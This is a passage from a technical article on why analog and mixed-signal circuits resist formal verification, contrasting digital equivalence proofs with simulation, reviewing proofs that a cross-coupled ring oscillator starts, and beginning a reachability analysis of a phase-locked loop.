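# Why analog and mixed-signal circuits resist formal checking of machine-generated designs

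## How proof accepts digital designs, and what analog circuits lack

An integrated circuit, or chip, is a piece of silicon that carries transistors, other components and the wiring between them. Digital circuits treat every voltage as either 0 or 1. In an analog circuit, the exact voltage matters because it represents something continuous, such as a sound, a temperature or a radio wave. Mixed-signal circuits combine the two. Most electronic systems need some analog circuitry to interact with the outside world, such as an amplifier for a sensor's signal or a converter that turns the amplified voltage into a number.

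Engineers try hard to find mistakes before *tape-out*, when they send the design files to a factory. *Chat Debugging* (2026), a study of people and AI systems working together to find faults in analog circuits, points out that engineers can change anything in the chip before tape-out, much as a programmer changes software. If a mistake turns up later, they have to revise the design.

Before tape-out, engineers can check a digital circuit using methods that include formal verification, a mathematical proof that the design meets a stated requirement. They check an analog circuit mostly by simulation, then measure the first chips. This difference matters in a new way now that optimization programs and language models produce circuits. A proof holds no matter who or what designed the circuit, but simulations cover only the conditions that engineers think to run, which they choose largely from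 experience with circuits that other engineers designed.

### Trusting the check instead of the machine

*Output gating* means accepting a machine's output only if it passes an independent check, so that nobody has to trust the machine. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) generalizes the idea for artificial intelligence. It requires a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's output affects its surroundings; a specification, which describes which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which supplies a proof or other quantitative guarantee that the output meets the specification within that world model. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the AI was made, and nobody has to understand its inner workings. This is practical because checking a proof takes far less effort than finding one. Dalrymple and colleagues put the size of a proof checker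 at a few hundred lines of human-written code, which is the part that people must understand.

They also grade verifiers from 0 to 10. A standardized set of tests gets a 2, a sound upper bound on the probability of failure gets a 9, and they count only grades of 8 and above as strong guarantees. One proposal they discuss extends the scheme to hardware, because attackers have broken formally verified systems through the physical properties of the underlying chips. It would start from simple devices that provably meet their specifications, including sensors and actuators, and combine them into larger systems. Sensors and actuators contain analog circuits, so the proposal depends on someone being able to prove things about those circuits.

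### A proof that two digital circuits agree

Suppose an engineer has written the function a·b + a·c, where each letter is one bit, the dot means AND and the plus sign means OR. A machine proposes a·(b + c) instead, which needs two gates where the original needs three. Equivalence checking is the task of proving that two circuit descriptions behave the same for every input. Three input bits allow eight inputs, so a table can hold the whole proof:

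| a | b | c | a·b + a·c | a·(b + c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns agree in every row. The engineer can use the smaller circuit without asking how the machine found it.

Tables quickly become useless as the number of inputs grows. If a, b and c are 64-bit words combined position by position, the block has 192 input bits and 2^192 possible inputs, about 6 × 10^57. Instead of listing them all, a solver feeds the same inputs to both circuits and compares each pair of output bits with an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. It then searches for an input that makes any of these gates output 1. At position 5, for example, if the bit of a is 0, both circuits output 0 whatever b and c contain.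 If it is 1, both circuits reduce to b + c at that position. The outputs match in both cases, so the solver needs two cases for position 5 and 128 for all 64 positions. Once it has ruled out every case, it has proved that the circuits are equivalent. Many solvers can also write out their steps so that a small separate program can check them.

Practical blocks are harder than this one because their bits interact. In an adder, the carry out of each position feeds the next. A checker can prove that the carry out of the lowest position is the same in both designs, use that fact at the second position, and continue through the word in 64 short proofs. This works when the two designs have corresponding internal points. Two multipliers with very different structures may have few such points, and a solver can still fail to prove them equivalent. For circuits with memory, the usual method is to pair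 the storage elements of the two designs and prove that the logic between those elements agrees.

In their survey *Formal Verification of Analog and Mixed Signal Designs*, Zaki, Tahar and Bois (2008) describe the general principle as a decision procedure that works symbolically over the whole range of inputs. They also note that digital functions have canonical representations, which are easy to compare because equal functions always have identical representations.

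All of this depends on three conditions. The circuit must have finitely many states, so that the search can end. Every gate must have an exact meaning; in the proof, an AND gate is only its truth table. And people must have good reason to trust the reference, since a circuit that provably matches a faulty reference has the same fault. This last condition fails fairly often. Verification engineers commonly complain of changing, incorrect and incomplete specifications, according to *Part 12* of Siemens' report on a 2022 survey of chip projects.

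A gate is a handful of transistors with continuous voltages. It behaves like its truth table only because someone designed it carefully, measured it, and published the loads and speeds at which designers may use it. Digital designers rely on that analog work every time they place the gate, and a proof of equivalence assumes that work was done correctly.

### What an analog designer works with

The behavior of an analog circuit follows equations of the form

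F(x, x′, u, p) = 0.

Here x lists the circuit's unknown voltages and currents, and x′ lists their rates of change over time. The inputs u include the incoming signal and the supply voltage. The parameters p include the widths and lengths of transistors, the values of resistors and capacitors, and the temperature. Most of the equations in F set the sum of the currents leaving a node (a point where components join) to zero.

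The smallest useful example is a resistor R connecting an input voltage u to a capacitor C. If x is the voltage on the capacitor, the circuit's equation is C·x′ + (x − u)/R = 0, where the first term is the current into the capacitor and the second is the current back through the resistor. If a transistor replaces the resistor, the second term becomes a long nonlinear formula. The manufacturer fits the formula's coefficients to measurements of test devices and supplies them in a process design kit (PDK), a set of files containing the device models and rules for one production process.

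The specification of an analog circuit is a list of limits on measured quantities. An amplifier might need a gain of at least 1,000, a bandwidth of at least 10 MHz and a power consumption of at most 1 mW. Chris Mueth of the instrument maker Keysight says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Mixed Messages Complicate Mixed-Signal* that 1,000 requirements are not uncommon for an analog radio-frequency chip. Jones writes in *Analog and Mixed Signal Verification*, a 2008 tutorial for digital verification specialists, that engineers set some of the numbers in the specification only after they have built and measured the chip.

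Jones describes the design process as a loop. The designer first picks a topology, which is the circuit's components and how they connect, often from a textbook or an earlier chip. Next the designer sizes the circuit by choosing widths, lengths and component values, usually starting from rough hand calculation and an educated guess. The designer then writes a netlist, a text list of the components and the nodes they connect, or draws a schematic from which software produces one. The designer simulates the circuit on a test bench, which is the set of stimuli, loads and measurements around it, and goes back to adjust the sizes. The loop ends when the circuit meets its most important limits and the other quantities are as good as the designer can get them. Even in 2008, some tools ran parts of the loop automatically. Some of these tools saved time by replacing transistor-level simulation with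 simplified equations, so their answers were only as good as the equations.

SPICE is the standard simulation program, and "SPICE simulation" has become the general term for solving a circuit's equations numerically for one set of inputs, parameters and starting conditions. Most SPICE simulation uses three kinds of analysis, which can all be illustrated with the resistor (R = 1 kΩ) and capacitor (C = 1 nF).

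DC analysis solves for the operating point, the steady voltages and currents around which the circuit is meant to work. Nothing changes in a steady state, so x′ is zero and the equation reduces to x = u. In a circuit with transistors, this step requires solving a set of nonlinear equations, which may have more than one solution.

AC analysis starts from the operating point that the DC analysis found. It replaces every nonlinear device with a linear approximation valid near that point, applies a small sine wave and computes the response at each frequency. In the example, the output amplitude at frequency f is 1/√(1 + (2πfRC)²) times the input amplitude, or 71 percent of it at 159 kHz. Time does not appear in the result, which Jones names as the first surprise for people who come from digital logic.

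Transient analysis computes the voltages over time in small steps. If the input jumps from 0 to 1 V and the step is 0.1 µs, the simplest method that simulators use puts the capacitor at 0.091 V after the first step, while the exact value is 0.095 V. Smaller steps reduce the error but lengthen the run. Jones reports transient simulations that took days or even weeks.

Many other analyses cover noise, distortion and circuits whose behavior repeats in cycles. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Analog Creates Ripples in Digital Verification*, Andy Heinig of the research institute Fraunhofer IIS counts 10 to 20 types of analog simulation, compared with one or two for digital circuits. Designers have traditionally judged analog results by looking at the curves.

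### From one simulation to a whole production run

The loop normally ends with a circuit that works for typical parameter values, but manufactured devices vary. Designers therefore simulate the circuit again at PVT corners, which are selected extreme combinations of manufacturing process, supply voltage and temperature. Devices drawn identically on the same chip also differ randomly, which is called mismatch. Monte Carlo simulation repeats a simulation with randomly drawn device parameters to estimate how often the circuit fails. On the scale of Dalrymple and colleagues, a fixed set of corner simulations would rank at about 2. Monte Carlo simulation would rank higher, though Jones objects that, unlike random testing of digital designs, it had no formal notion of coverage with which an engineer could measure how much of the circuit's behavior the runs had exercised.

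Whether a fault shows up can depend on which conditions are chosen. *Symbolic Model Checking of Analog/Mixed-Signal Circuits* (Walter, Little and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of an integrator, a circuit that turns a square wave into a triangle wave. Its output starts at −1,000 mV, then alternately rises and falls for 100 µs at a time, and must stay between −2,000 and +2,000 mV. The nominal slope is 20 mV per microsecond, but it can be anywhere from 18 to 22 because capacitors differ.

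If both slopes are 22 mV/µs, the output swings forever between −1,000 and +1,200 mV, and if both are 18 mV/µs, it swings forever between −1,000 and +800 mV. A designer who simulates only these two extremes would find no problem. But if the output rises at 22 mV/µs and falls at 18 mV/µs, it gains 400 mV in every cycle, and its third peak, 500 µs after the start, reaches the limit of 2,000 mV.

Walter and colleagues think it highly unlikely that a simulation with random variation would reveal the fault. That seems right if the simulator draws new slopes for each half of the cycle, because most of the drift then cancels out. If it instead drew two unequal slopes once and kept them throughout, the drift would build up over a long enough run. Whether random simulation exposes the fault therefore depends on how the slopes are drawn. A method that covers the whole range of slopes at once avoids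 this weakness, which is the case Walter and colleagues make for formal verification.

Analog faults reach manufactured chips. Semiconductor Engineering reported that in the 2022 survey, which the Wilson Research Group ran with Siemens, 47 percent of chips with fewer than a million gates needed another round of design and manufacture because of analog problems. Engineers often quote an older figure, which Walter and colleagues take from an earlier source, that analog and mixed-signal circuits cause 50 percent of the errors that lead to a redesign. That figure is a share of errors, whereas the 2022 figure is a share of small chips, some of which may also have had logic errors. *Analog surges as cause of IC respins* (Dempsey, 2020) reports that in the 2020 survey, for chips of all sizes, respondents named the tuning of analog circuits as a cause in 41 percent of cases, almost twice the 2018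 level. None of these surveys confirms or refutes the claim that half of all errors leading to a redesign are analog.

Redesigns in general have since become more common. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), 5 percent of respondents on chip projects reported that their first silicon was good enough for production, down from 14.4 percent in 2024. Siemens does not attribute the drop to analog circuits or any other single cause. It also recruited participants differently before 2024, so the results cannot be reliably compared with the 2022 survey.

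### Where the digital conditions fail

A node in an analog circuit can take infinitely many voltages, so no search through all its states can finish. Proof is still possible, since mathematicians prove statements about continuous quantities, and reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state a system can enter from given starting states and parameters. But analog verification cannot simply reuse digital methods. Early attempts to do so divided each signal's range into discrete steps. Zaki and colleagues point out that this makes the number of states explode and introduces a rounding error that must be accounted for.

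Analog circuits also lack parts with an exact meaning, which is a bigger loss. F contains device equations that the manufacturer has fitted to measurements, so a proof about F applies to the chip only as far as the fit is good. The parameters p vary at random from chip to chip and from device to device. Noise, the small random fluctuation of every voltage and current, disturbs x even when p stays fixed. Because of this randomness, for some properties we can prove only the probability that they hold.

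The physical layout also matters, because its wires and neighboring devices add small unwanted resistances and capacitances, called parasitics, that do not appear in the designer's netlist. At high frequencies they significantly change the circuit's response, and Zaki and colleagues also trace unwanted offset voltages in amplifiers to them. Engineers therefore extract a second netlist from the finished layout and simulate it too. In recent manufacturing processes, this netlist can be much larger than the original. In Semiconductor Engineering's article on mixed-signal risk, Benjamin Prautsch of Fraunhofer IIS warns that even an expert's intuition about these effects is no longer enough, since one unexpected parasitic can critically change how a transistor behaves.

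Two analog circuits never behave identically, so an equivalence check has to test whether they agree within a tolerance. Zaki and colleagues write the problem as ∀Ip ∀Par. Mod1(C) ∼ Mod2(C), which means that for all input signals Ip and all parameter variations Par, the two models of circuit C must stand in the relation ∼, which somebody has to define. For digital circuits the relation is equality. If design A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C, so a team can replace a circuit ten times, with a proof at each step, and the last version will still equal the original. Differences within a tolerance can add up, so ten analog replacements that each stay within 1 percent of the last can end about 10 percent away from the original. Analog circuits also have no canonical form that would be identical for circuits with equal behavior. Zaki and colleagues found that every method in their survey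 needed advance knowledge of the design under test, which is a problem when a machine-generated design resembles no textbook circuit.

Analog designers have a reply to some of this, which Jones presents sympathetically. Most analog circuits behave linearly in some domain. An amplifier, for example, is linear in voltage, and a phase-locked loop, which keeps an oscillator in step with a reference signal, is linear in phase. A few parameters describe an ideal linear system completely, and AC analysis computes its response over the full range of frequencies. These designers therefore consider AC analysis a formal method already for every property that the linear model contains, and they see dividing a well-understood linear circuit into discrete states to suit a digital tool as a step backward.

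The reply leaves out distortion and other nonlinear effects, as its supporters accept. It also assumes that the circuit sits at the operating point the simulator used to build the linear model. If the circuit settles somewhere else, or does not settle at all, the AC results are correct for a condition that the chip never reaches. Jones grants that neither linear analysis nor any other technique analog designers then used could verify this assumption.

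## A ring oscillator that may not start

Most chips need an oscillator, a circuit whose output keeps swinging between high and low, to time their digital logic. A common kind is a ring of inverters, each of which turns a high input into a low output and a low input into a high one. In a ring of three, every change comes back reversed, so the voltages never settle.

In 2008, engineers at the chip-design company Rambus gave formal-verification researchers a less obvious ring, with an even number of inverters. Jones, who worked at Rambus, printed the whole circuit in his tutorial, where it has 16 transistors and a netlist of about 20 lines. According to Yan and Greenstreet's *Oscillator Verification with Probability One* (2012), the engineers asked whether the circuit starts from every possible set of initial voltages for a given choice of transistor sizes, and for which range of sizes it is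 certain to start. They had seen oscillators of this type fail in the test lab.

The 16 transistors form eight inverters. Four of them, the forward inverters, make a ring through nodes X1, X2, X3 and X4 and back to X1. The other four are bridge inverters, also called cross-coupled inverters. Two connect X1 and X3, one in each direction, and the other two connect X2 and X4 in the same way.

### Two sets of inverters in conflict

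A digital model treats each inverter as a NOT gate. X2 is then the opposite of X1, and X3 is the opposite of X2, so X3 equals X1. But a bridge inverter runs from X1 to X3, which makes X3 the opposite of X1. No assignment of zeros and ones satisfies both conditions. Leaving out the bridge inverters removes the contradiction but gives the wrong circuit, since a plain ring of four inverters settles with alternate nodes high and low instead of oscillating. Jones explains that the real circuit oscillates because of the bridges, and that its behavior depends on the relative strengths of the transistors.

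Yan and Greenstreet describe the strengths with one number, s, the size of the bridge inverters divided by the size of the forward inverters. If s is very small, the forward ring dominates, and the circuit locks up with X1 and X3 low and X2 and X4 high, or the reverse. If s is very large, each pair of bridge inverters acts as a memory cell that holds one of its nodes high and the other low. Each of the two cells can hold either value, so the circuit can lock up in four states. At intermediate values of s, the forward inverters keep overturning the values the bridge pairs hold, and the circuit oscillates.

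### What simulation and linear analysis leave unchecked

SPICE first looks for a DC operating point to use as the initial state of a transient simulation. *DC Operating Point Analysis* (Zaki, Mitchell and Greenstreet, 2009) explains why this goes wrong for a ring oscillator. A good oscillator has no stable operating point, while a badly sized one may have several. When the simulator reports an error, designers usually set some node voltages by hand. Alternatively, they raise the supply gradually from zero and let the numerical details of the algorithm determine which state the circuit reaches. Both workarounds add constraints that the real circuit doesn't have, so a faulty design can work in simulation and fail in hardware.

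Jones notes that for some sizes of this circuit, the behavior depends critically on the initial voltages. A designer who starts every simulation with X1 high and X3 low could see a clean oscillation each time, but the chip might power up with both low and stay there.

Some analog designers already regard linear analysis as a formal method. They compare it to treating a digital circuit as logic, which ignores delay and noise but captures the designer's intent. By converting the simulator's variables, Rambus engineers extended linear analysis to circuits that are linear in quantities other than voltage or current. For an oscillator with a control input, the natural variable is frequency, so an engineer can calculate how the frequency responds to small changes in the control voltage.

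All of this is sound for an oscillator that is already running. Yan and Greenstreet agree, in the slides for their paper, that it's easy to show the oscillation is stable once it exists. But start-up remains unchecked for this circuit. The locked-up state is also an operating point, and AC analysis there would be just as accurate, but it would describe a circuit that produces no output.

### Finding every resting point

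Greenstreet and Yang (2008) answered part of the Rambus question by applying linear analysis at every equilibrium of the circuit instead of just one. An equilibrium is a set of node voltages at which the currents into each node sum to zero, so the voltages stay constant. It's stable if the circuit returns to it after a small disturbance, and the oscillator can lock up at any stable equilibrium.

Finding all the equilibria is the hard part, because the equations are nonlinear and a general solver can miss solutions. According to Yan and Greenstreet, the 2008 method relies on the fact that transistor currents are monotonic: when one voltage rises and the others stay fixed, the current never reverses its trend. This reduces the search to one dimension, however many stages the ring has. At each equilibrium, Greenstreet and Yang replaced the circuit with its linear approximation and calculated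 the eigenvalues, which give the rates at which small disturbances grow or shrink. If every eigenvalue has a negative real part, these disturbances die out and the equilibrium is stable. They found no stable equilibrium for 0.625 < s < 2.25.

A hand calculation shows where the lower limit comes from. It uses the simple transistor formula in Zaki, Mitchell and Greenstreet's paper and assumes that each inverter pulls up and down equally well. Let V be the supply voltage and Vt the threshold at which a transistor starts to conduct. Suppose X2 and X4 rest at a high voltage h, while X1 and X3 rest at V − h, which is below Vt. With a = h − Vt and b = 2h − V − Vt, the forward inverter pushes a current of a² − b² into X2, in suitable units, and the bridge inverter draws s·a² out. The two currents balance when b² = (1 − s)·a².

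If X2 rises by a tiny amount δ and X4 falls by the same amount, the forward inverter's current falls by 2bδ, which tends to bring X2 back. But the bridge inverter takes its input from X4, so it draws 2saδ less current, which tends to raise X2 further. X1 and X3 also respond, but this only makes the voltages spiral. The locked state is stable if b > s·a. Together with the balance condition, this means 1 − s > s², or s < 0.618.

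That is very close to 0.625. The same formula is much less accurate for the upper limit, giving about 3 instead of 2.25. The limits therefore depend on the transistor model, and a range calculated for one manufacturing process may be wrong for another.

Zaki, Mitchell and Greenstreet automated this kind of search. One program looks for regions of voltages that might contain an equilibrium, and another tries to confirm each region and shrink it. The first program then searches the remaining space until it has proved that it contains no more equilibria. They tried the method on plain rings without bridges. Rings with an odd number of inverters had one equilibrium, which was unstable, while those with an even number had three, two of them stable. The largest ring had 25 inverters and took less than five minutes to verify, plus about 20 minutes to generate the equations. However, the second program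 could miss an equilibrium very close to another.

Tiwary, Gupta and colleagues at Cadence, which sells chip-design software, turned a SPICE-type simulation problem into a search that a satisfiability solver can complete exhaustively (*First steps towards SAT-based formal analog verification*, 2009). Such solvers can also prove that two digital circuits are equivalent. The researchers replaced the transistor equations with conservative approximations, ranges meant to contain the true current. Their later patent, *Boolean satisfiability based verification of analog circuits* (2012), lists among the inputs a description of how current depends on voltage, so any proof is relative to that description. Jones, who calls the tool iSPICE, found it promising because it benefits from every improvement in the solvers.

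Yan and Greenstreet object that Tiwary and colleagues picked out the oscillator's stable equilibria by requiring at least one node to be within 0.2 V of the supply or ground, without explaining where that figure came from or whether it was safe. The objection looks serious because in the hand calculation above, with a 1.8 V supply, a 0.4 V threshold and s = 0.5, the locked circuit has all four nodes about 0.32 V from the supply or ground. A search with that requirement would miss this state.

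Ruling out stable equilibria also answers only part of the original question. As Greenstreet and Yang noted, a circuit that never comes to rest might still oscillate at a multiple of the intended frequency or behave chaotically.

### Why no oscillator starts from everywhere

Yan and Greenstreet set out to prove that the circuit reaches the right oscillation from all starting voltages, and found that no oscillator can do this. Their proof assumes only that the circuit's voltages stay within bounds and that its equations are smooth. Under these conditions, starting states that are close together stay close together for any fixed length of time, so the whole set of starting states stays in one piece as the circuit runs.

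Each node can start anywhere between roughly 0 V and the supply voltage, so the set of all starting states is a solid block. The intended oscillation is a closed loop inside that block, and the states near the loop form a ring with a hole through the middle. A solid block cannot become such a ring without tearing, so there must be some starting states that never approach the loop.

With eight identical inverters, starting states from which this circuit never oscillates are easy to find. If X1 exactly equals X3 and X2 exactly equals X4, the bridge inverters have no difference to amplify, and all four nodes drift to the voltage at which an inverter's output equals its input. This point is an unstable equilibrium, like a pencil balanced on its tip, so the 2008 analysis correctly did not count it as a lock-up. But in the equations, which contain no noise, the circuit reaches this point from every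 starting state with this symmetry and stays there forever.

The strongest claim that can still be proved is that failure has probability zero. Yan and Greenstreet proved this with a "cone argument", which generalizes earlier work by Mitchell and Greenstreet. They represent each pair of opposite nodes by the difference and sum of their voltages. Near the failing equilibrium, the differences grow while the sums settle.

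Suppose the differences double every 10 picoseconds, and two copies of the circuit start with the same sums, but one difference is 1 microvolt larger in the second copy. After 20 doublings, or 200 picoseconds, the gap between the copies has grown to about 1 volt, so they can't both still be close to the failing equilibrium. Therefore, for any given pair of sums, at most one pair of differences can keep the circuit there forever.

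The block of starting states has four dimensions, two for the sums and two for the differences. Each pair of sums has at most one failing pair of differences, so the failing states form at most a two-dimensional surface. Such a surface has zero volume in four dimensions, so a starting state drawn at random from the block has zero probability of being on it.

In a real circuit, the growth rates change from place to place, so the proof needs a condition that holds throughout a region around the equilibrium. Consider the separation between two copies, and write Δd₁ and Δd₂ for its parts along the differences and Δc₁ and Δc₂ for its parts along the sums. The cone is the set of separations for which

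Δd₁² + Δd₂² − Δc₁² − Δc₂² > 0,

meaning that the growing parts outweigh the shrinking ones. The proof must show that a separation inside the cone stays inside it and keeps growing.

The claim that failure has probability zero depends on how the starting voltages are distributed. After a long time without power, all four nodes may be near 0 V, which puts the circuit very close to the failing surface. Noise and small differences between the inverters will then push it away, but the model includes neither. The theorem also sets no limit on how long this takes. Yan and Greenstreet argue that the result is still enough for designers, who don't worry about a fault that occurs with probability zero.

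The cone argument covers only the neighborhood of the failing equilibrium. For the rest of the block, Yan and Greenstreet used reachability analysis. They estimate in their slides that using the full four-dimensional equations would have taken at least 450 days, with 16⁴ small cubes to check at 10 minutes or more each. They therefore first proved that the sums quickly settle into a narrow range, which left only 0.45 percent of the space. They then treated the circuit as two-dimensional and included the remaining variation of the sums as an error term. For inverters of equal size, the reachability computation took less than five minutes. It showed that the circuit reaches the intended oscillation, which also excludes chaotic motion and oscillation at a multiple of the frequency. With wider error margins, the proof covers every ratio from 0.67 to 2.0.

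### A proof that a second program can check

Eight years after Rambus published the problem, Jones returned to it with a different kind of proof. In *Verifying Inevitability of Oscillation in Ring Oscillators Using the Deductive SOS-QE Approach*, Ul Asad and Jones (2016) look for certificates, which are functions of the node voltages that can only rise or only fall as the circuit runs. They never compute how the voltages themselves change over time.

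One certificate falls everywhere outside a region, which forces the circuit into that region. Another is zero on the failing states and rises everywhere else nearby, so a circuit that starts next to those states has to leave. A third falls until the circuit is close to the intended loop. The proof for the even ring needed a fourth certificate to show that the sums settle. The argument has no time limit, whereas each step of a reachability computation covers a finite period.

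To find a certificate, the computer must prove that a polynomial is never negative. One way is to write it as a sum of squares. For example, x² − 2xy + 2y² equals (x − y)² + y², so it can't be negative. A numerical program searches for polynomials of this form. Because its arithmetic involves rounding, ul Asad and Jones pass each result to a second program, which checks the conditions exactly. If a certificate fails, they search again with a more complicated polynomial. This is output gating on a small scale, because nobody has to trust the numerical search. The four searches for the even ring took about 10,600 seconds, while the exact checks took about 13.

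The whole proof takes longer than the paper suggests. Ul Asad and Jones report a total of about 6,500 seconds, compared with about 22,000 for a 2014 version of the reachability proof. But the entries in their table add up to about 10,600 seconds, and the 6,500 figure appears to omit the third certificate. That makes their method about twice as fast, not counting failed searches.

A more important weakness is the circuit model. Ul Asad and Jones represent each inverter by a polynomial of degree 7, fitted by least squares to simulations with a simple transistor model. A least-squares fit is close to the curve on average but doesn't enclose it. The exact check therefore applies only to the polynomial, and the proof doesn't account for the error between the polynomial and the inverter. By contrast, the linear approximations in Yan and Greenstreet's computation have explicit error bounds.

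| Proof | What it establishes | Device model | Size ratio covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenstreet and Yang | No stable equilibrium | Transistors with monotonic currents | 0.625 < s < 2.25 |
| Yan and Greenstreet | Correct oscillation with probability one | Equations built from the netlist, with error bounds | 0.67 ≤ s ≤ 2.0 |
| Ul Asad and Jones | Correct oscillation from all but a negligible set of states | Degree-7 polynomial fitted to a simple transistor model | No range reported |

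### Designs outside the proved range

These ranges exclude some oscillators that designers recommend. For a ring with four main and four cross-coupled inverters, a rule of thumb in *IEEE Solid-State Circuits Magazine* (2019) is to make the main inverters twice as strong as the cross-coupled ones. In Yan and Greenstreet's notation that is s = 0.5, below both lower limits in the table. The article's circuit doesn't necessarily lock up, because its transistors have channels only 40 nanometers long and the simple formula describes such devices poorly. But a proof for it would have to start again with the right device model. Yan and Greenstreet list newer manufacturing processes as future work, along with rings of six or more stages, where unwanted oscillation at higher frequencies becomes more likely.

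The same article warns that with larger ratios, mismatch can cause lock-up. Describing the circuit with a single number s leaves out mismatch, because it treats all forward inverters as identical and all bridge inverters as identical. Kim, Song and colleagues (2013) used simulation to address this problem in *Verifying start-up failures in coupled ring oscillators in presence of variability*. Their program divides the space of starting states into a grid and uses an optimization algorithm to look for starting points that lead to start-up failures. Jaeha Kim, one of the team, had helped write the original Rambus problem and had argued for linear analysis.

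According to its description, the resulting tool, *GCHECK*, used 1,000 Monte Carlo samples for 7 to 60 starting conditions in runs that took at most four hours. It found circuits that didn't oscillate, oscillated in the wrong way or behaved chaotically. This kind of search can miss a bad state between samples, so it proves less than the reachability computation, but it includes random variation that the proofs leave out.

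### Test chips that locked up

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2011) report manufacturing an oscillator of this family in *Stable Equilibrium State Analysis of the Differential Ring Oscillator*. It had four stages, each with two inputs and two outputs, and used a 0.13-micrometer process with a 1.5 V supply. The first chip produced no output, and the voltages they measured at its internal nodes matched a stable equilibrium.

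Their explanation starts from a chip in which the two inputs of each stage have the same voltage. Each stage then behaves like a single inverter with a falling curve f, and the voltage x at the first stage must satisfy x = f(f(f(f(x)))). One solution is the voltage at which a stage's output equals its input. The gain there is high, so a little noise starts the oscillation. But there may also be two voltages m and n for which f(m) = n and f(n) = m, so that the stages alternate between m and n around the ring. If the gain of a stage is below √2 at both voltages, disturbances die out and the circuit stays in that state instead of oscillating.

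The limit is √2 because the signal must not shrink on its way around the ring, and a stage's gain has dropped by a factor of √2 at the frequency where each of the four stages delays the signal by an eighth of a cycle. With three stages, the equation becomes x = f(f(f(x))). Its right-hand side falls as x rises, so the equation has only one solution, the high-gain one.

Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation on two more versions of the chip, and both results fit it. For the first, they changed one metal layer to bypass a stage, and the resulting three-stage oscillator ran. The second kept all four stages and added a start-up circuit, and it ran at 400 MHz.

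An ordinary circuit simulator also reproduces the first chip's lock-up if the run begins with the supply switching on, so simulation could have caught this fault, provided someone chose that starting condition. The team write that earlier designers often overlooked the parts of the curve f away from its midpoint, where the stable equilibria lie.

While the oscillator is off, the start-up circuit weakly pulls one input of the first stage up and the other down, so that the ring begins with a large voltage difference and an average voltage near the middle. The circuit draws less than 0.04 mA of extra current, and only in the off state. It also makes verification easier, because engineers only have to show that the oscillator starts from the states the start-up circuit can produce across all manufacturing variations, rather than from every possible state.

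## A phase-locked loop proved to lock

Even when a ring oscillator starts reliably, its frequency drifts with temperature and supply voltage and differs from chip to chip. A phase-locked loop corrects the frequency by comparing the oscillator with a slower, more accurate reference signal, usually from a quartz crystal. If the reference runs at 27 MHz and the chip needs 27 GHz, the loop has to hold the oscillator at exactly 1,000 cycles per reference cycle.

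The loop has five parts. A frequency divider produces one output cycle for every 1,000 cycles of the oscillator. A phase-frequency detector, a small digital circuit, compares the divider's output with the reference and detects which comes first. A charge pump pushes a fixed current into a loop filter while the oscillator is late and draws current out while it is early. The filter, made of resistors and capacitors, turns these pulses into a control voltage. That voltage sets the frequency of the fifth part, a voltage-controlled oscillator. The loop is locked when the divider's output and the reference agree in frequency and in phase, the position within a cycle.

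A loop can fail to lock in several ways. The oscillator may not start. The loop may settle at the wrong frequency, for example because the control voltage has reached the supply and cannot rise. It may also dither, with the frequency moving back and forth around the right value forever. A simulation can miss any of these failures if it begins from a favorable state or ends too early. Long simulations also take a lot of computation. If the simulator takes 20 steps per oscillation and the loop needs 1,800 reference cycles to lock, with 1,000 oscillations per cycle, a single run takes 36 million steps.

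In *Formal Verification of Phase-Locked Loops Using Reachability Analysis and Continuization* (2011), Althoff, Rajhans and colleagues proved that a 27 GHz phase-locked loop locks and stays locked. Their method is easier to follow starting with a much smaller circuit.

### Reachability on one resistor and one capacitor

For example, a 1 kΩ resistor, accurate to 10 percent, charges a 1 pF capacitor. When the input jumps from 0 to 1 V, the capacitor's voltage is x(t) = 1 − e^(−t/RC). After 2 nanoseconds it has reached 0.838 V if R is 1.1 kΩ and 0.892 V if R is 0.9 kΩ. Every resistance in between gives a voltage in between, so the reachable set at that moment is the interval from 0.838 to 0.892 V.

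Two simulations are enough here because the response is monotone in R, so a larger resistance always slows the charging. A nonlinear circuit's response may not be monotone. The Rambus ring oscillator locks up at both extremes of its size ratio, so simulating only those extremes would reveal nothing about the working range between them. Feedback can cause a similar problem in a phase-locked loop, where a larger pump current corrects the phase faster but can overshoot, so the slowest lock may occur at a current inside the allowed range. Ten uncertain parameters already give 1,024 combinations of extremes, and the worst case may not be among them.

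Reachability analysis instead moves the whole set of possible states forward in time, step by step. The exact set rarely has a simple shape, so the program encloses it in a shape that is easy to store. This over-approximation contains every reachable state and usually some unreachable ones. If it contains no forbidden state, the circuit can never enter one. If it does contain a forbidden state, the analysis is inconclusive, because the circuit may never reach that state.

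The resistor and capacitor are enough to show how a correct circuit becomes unprovable. In each step of 0.5 ns, the capacitor closes a fraction b of its remaining gap to 1 V:

x_new = x + b(1 − x),

where b lies between 0.365 and 0.426, depending on R. Suppose a program stores only the lowest and highest possible x. To find the highest new voltage, it puts the highest x into the first term and the lowest x into the second, although the capacitor can't have both voltages at once. After four steps the program's interval runs from 0.730 to 1.012 V. If the specification asks for at least 0.8 V after 2 ns, the circuit meets it with room to spare, but the program can't prove it. Smaller steps make the interval even wider.

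This can be fixed by rewriting the formula as 1 − x_new = (1 − b)(1 − x), where x appears only once on the right. The same program then finds 0.838 to 0.892 V. Larger circuits seldom have such a simple fix. *Applications of Polyhedral Computations to the Analysis and Verification of Hardware* describes this problem in oscillators, where over-approximation can prevent a forward computation from finding a set of states that the circuit never leaves. A better technique combines forward and backward computation and repeatedly divides the states more finely.

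### The loop as a hybrid automaton

Althoff and colleagues analyzed a behavioral model of the loop, which replaces its transistors with a simplified description. The model has five variables: three filter voltages, the phase of the reference and the phase of the divider's output. One of the voltages is across a 25 pF capacitor that accumulates corrections over many cycles, and the other two are in a faster path that responds to the latest phase difference.

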